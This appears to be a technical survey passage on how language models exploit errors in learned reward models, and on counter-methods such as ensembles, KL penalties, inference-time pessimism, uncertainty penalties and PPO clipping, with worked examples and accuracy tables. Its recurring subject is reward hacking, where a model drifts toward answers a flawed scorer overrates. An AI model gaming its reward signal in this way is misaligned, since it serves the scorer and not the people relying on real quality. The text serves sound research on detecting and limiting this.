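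No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. If they all give long answers an extra point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. To tell the two cases apart, developers need outside evidence about quality, such as a program that checks the final answer. One stronger reward model isn't enough as a reference, because any noise in its scores looks like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this problem, and suggest using different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate model.

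Work since 2023 has supported Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but that exploitation persists if they share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was trained on the combined judgments of several evaluator models. Its accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then declined with longer training while the evaluators' scores kept rising. Training on a single evaluator led to the same late collapse, although the ensemble's scores were less erratic. A deployment test that relies on a learned harm score, like the one by Chittepu and colleagues, can't detect errors in that score either.

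### Staying close to the original model

Developers can also limit how far training moves a language model from its original behavior. The standard method maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its weight by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 148 when β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β.

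In the example with the overrated 1%, this policy gives a correct answer 64% of the time with β = 1 and 91% with β = 0.2. With β = 0.05 it is correct only 48% of the time, because the overrated answers make up 52% of its output. Weakening the penalty therefore first raises quality and then lowers it, as drawing more answers does in best-of-N selection.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a method that limits departures from the original model more strictly. It is called inference-time pessimism because it works when the language model answers a prompt and requires no further training. Its penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the variance of the importance weights between the new policy and the original model. Write r̂(y) for the score of answer y, R for the highest possible score and η for the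 size of the penalty. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the original model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/η) over these answers is one. This quantity is the answer's multiplier.
3. Go through a batch of N answers and accept each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by (R − λ)/η, the largest multiplier possible.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the method accepts none, return one more draw from the original model.

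The multiplier is the probability that the method returns an answer divided by the probability that the original model produces it. In the running example with η = 0.2, the threshold is 0.41. Ordinary wrong answers score below that and get a multiplier of zero, while correct answers get 1.94 and overrated ones get 2.94. The method therefore returns a correct answer 97% of the time and an overrated one 3% of the time, however large N is. It usually accepts an answer after about three draws.

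The choice of η still matters. With η = 10, 51% of the answers are correct, which is hardly better than the original model. With η = 0.002 or less, the method returns only overrated answers.

A chi-squared penalty works better here because an answer's multiplier grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty size is 0.05, no multiplier can exceed 21. Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty of the same size, the multiplier of a rare answer could reach hundreds of millions.

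### The coverage condition and the guarantee

The guarantee depends on data coverage, here meaning how readily the original model produces good answers. Huang and colleagues compare their method with any policy π* and define

C = E_π*[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_ref is the original model. If π* gives only correct answers and the original model is correct half the time, C is 2. If the original model is correct once in 1,000 answers, C is 1,000. They also write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers.

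They prove that no method of choosing answers can guarantee a loss much smaller than √C · ε relative to π*. For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, the loss is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the draw is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the draw is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be as large as about ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly 0.01 when ε = 0.001 and coverage is good, which is ten times the unavoidable loss.

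For inference-time pessimism, the loss is at most a constant times

√C · ε + η · C + ε²/η

once N is larger than about R/η, up to a logarithm. N doesn't appear in this bound, so drawing more answers can't push the loss above it. With η = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C · ε, the best possible guarantee apart from a constant. But developers rarely know ε or C, so in practice they have to tune η. The guarantee also allows quality to fall somewhat as N grows if the method had been doing better than the bound.

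Best-of-N can match this guarantee under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its average. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two conditions are the same for a policy that gives the original model's correct answers in their original proportions. Huang and colleagues used tasks with right-or-wrong answers in all their experiments except a preliminary study, so they expected best-of-N with a well-chosen N to do nearly as well in those experiments.

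### When inference-time pessimism helped and when it lost quality

Huang and colleagues tested five language models and four reward models, drawing about 20,000 answers to each prompt. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B, as a percentage of its original accuracy. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers, and pessimism used the best value of η. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

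| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With OASST, best-of-N made the model perform worse than no selection, while adding pessimism produced a small gain. With ARMO-RM, pessimism reduced the improvement by about ten percentage points on both tasks.

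The full results, which cover four language models and add college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry, show the same pattern. Pessimism had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The setup also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned η but fixed N at a very large value. Their method is most useful to someone who has a weak reward model and can't tell when to stop drawing answers.

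### The caution method

Yu and colleagues call inference-time pessimism overly conservative because it limits every departure from the original model, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about the answer. Their own method, caution, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error can serve as the penalty. Training it requires no human labels, only prompts and the language model's own answers to them.

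Yu and colleagues trained this network on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on three sets of tasks. The table shows the peak percentage accuracy over all values of N, then the accuracy at N = 512. The middle column shows the results of picking the answer with the smallest penalty, regardless of reward.

| Tasks | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
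| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution raised peak accuracy on all three sets and removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, adding the reward model's scores to the penalty gave worse results than the penalty alone. All these results come from one language model and one reward model, OASST, with which inference-time pessimism had also helped most. They don't show how much caution would raise or lower accuracy with a better reward model.

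Part of the gain comes from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long solution that was wrong and ignored the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th place and moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but some don't present it as instructed, and the penalty filters those out. This improves measured accuracy even when the reasoning was already right. A penalty that works this way would also miss a wrong answer in a familiar style.

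The results depend on a good measure of unfamiliarity. The penalty was much less useful when Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict the output of a random network instead. Peak accuracy on GSM8K was 77.0% with that penalty alone, compared with 78.9% with the reward model alone in that experiment. Larger networks predicted the activations about twice as accurately as smaller ones but gave lower peak accuracy, because they could also predict the activations for unusual answers.

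Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a similar penalty during training. They observed that answers which exploit the reward model are usually outliers in its internal representation, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They penalize that distance and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. They argue that the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty restricts a model too much because it applies to every token (a word or part of a word). A distance penalty lets the wording change as long as the answer remains typical in the features that the reward model uses. Developers can also track the share of outliers during training and stop when it rises.

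### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models on a reward, has another kind of pessimism built in. It works in rounds. In each round the current model produces answers, and the algorithm uses them to update the model. Let w be a token's importance weight, with the updated model as the target policy and the model that produced the answer as the logging policy. The advantage A is how much better the result was than expected. In the form given in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO maximizes the average of

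min( w · A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where clip replaces any w outside the limits by the nearer limit. The minimum can never exceed w · A, the plain importance-weighted estimate, so the objective is a pessimistic bound on it. The table shows how this works for good and bad results.

| Advantage | w | Plain estimate | PPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
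| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The objective gives no extra credit for raising the token's probability by more than 20% when the result is good, or for lowering it by more than 20% when the result is bad. If the probability of a bad result's token rises, the objective counts the full loss. This avoids the earlier problem with costs, where capping the weights made a harmful policy look safe.

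PPO's clipping slows the exploitation of a reward model but doesn't prevent it, because its pessimism concerns the size of each update, not the accuracy of the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer, the answer's advantage is positive and PPO makes it more likely. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1% and each round raises that probability to the limit of 1.2 times its previous value. It passes 50% after 22 rounds.

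### What tight clipping costs reasoning models

The same limit also slows increases in the probability of useful but rare tokens. If an update multiplies a token's odds by 1.35, a probability of 1% rises to about 1.35%, which exceeds PPO's limit. A probability of 90% rises only to 92%, which is well within it. The upper limit therefore mostly restricts increases for tokens that the model rarely uses.

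Several studies from 2025 found that this narrows exploration in models trained to reason. They measure exploration by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. *DLER* (2025) examined which tokens the upper limit affected. Many were transitional words that begin a new step of reasoning, and they tended to have low probability and to appear where entropy was high. Raising only the upper limit reduced the collapse in entropy. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* reports that the same change made exploration more efficient and learning more robust.

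*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effects of the two limits by analyzing training on random rewards, from which a model learns nothing. Under the paper's conditions, the upper limit on good results lowers entropy, and the lower limit on bad results raises it. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, adjusting the limits prevented entropy from collapsing and increased the share of problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts.

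Removing the clipping limits doesn't reliably preserve variety. In simulations with two actions and random rewards, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that unclipped training increased entropy only when the model already strongly favored one action.

The evidence that tight clipping narrows exploration is stronger than the evidence that it slows learning overall, but it comes mostly from tasks where a program can check the final answer. In those tasks, a rare token that earns a high reward has usually helped to solve the problem. With a learned reward model, the token may instead belong to an answer that the reward model overrates. A higher upper limit would let both kinds of token spread faster. With a limit of 1.3 instead of 1.2, a token's probability could rise from 1% to over 50% in 15 rounds instead of 22.
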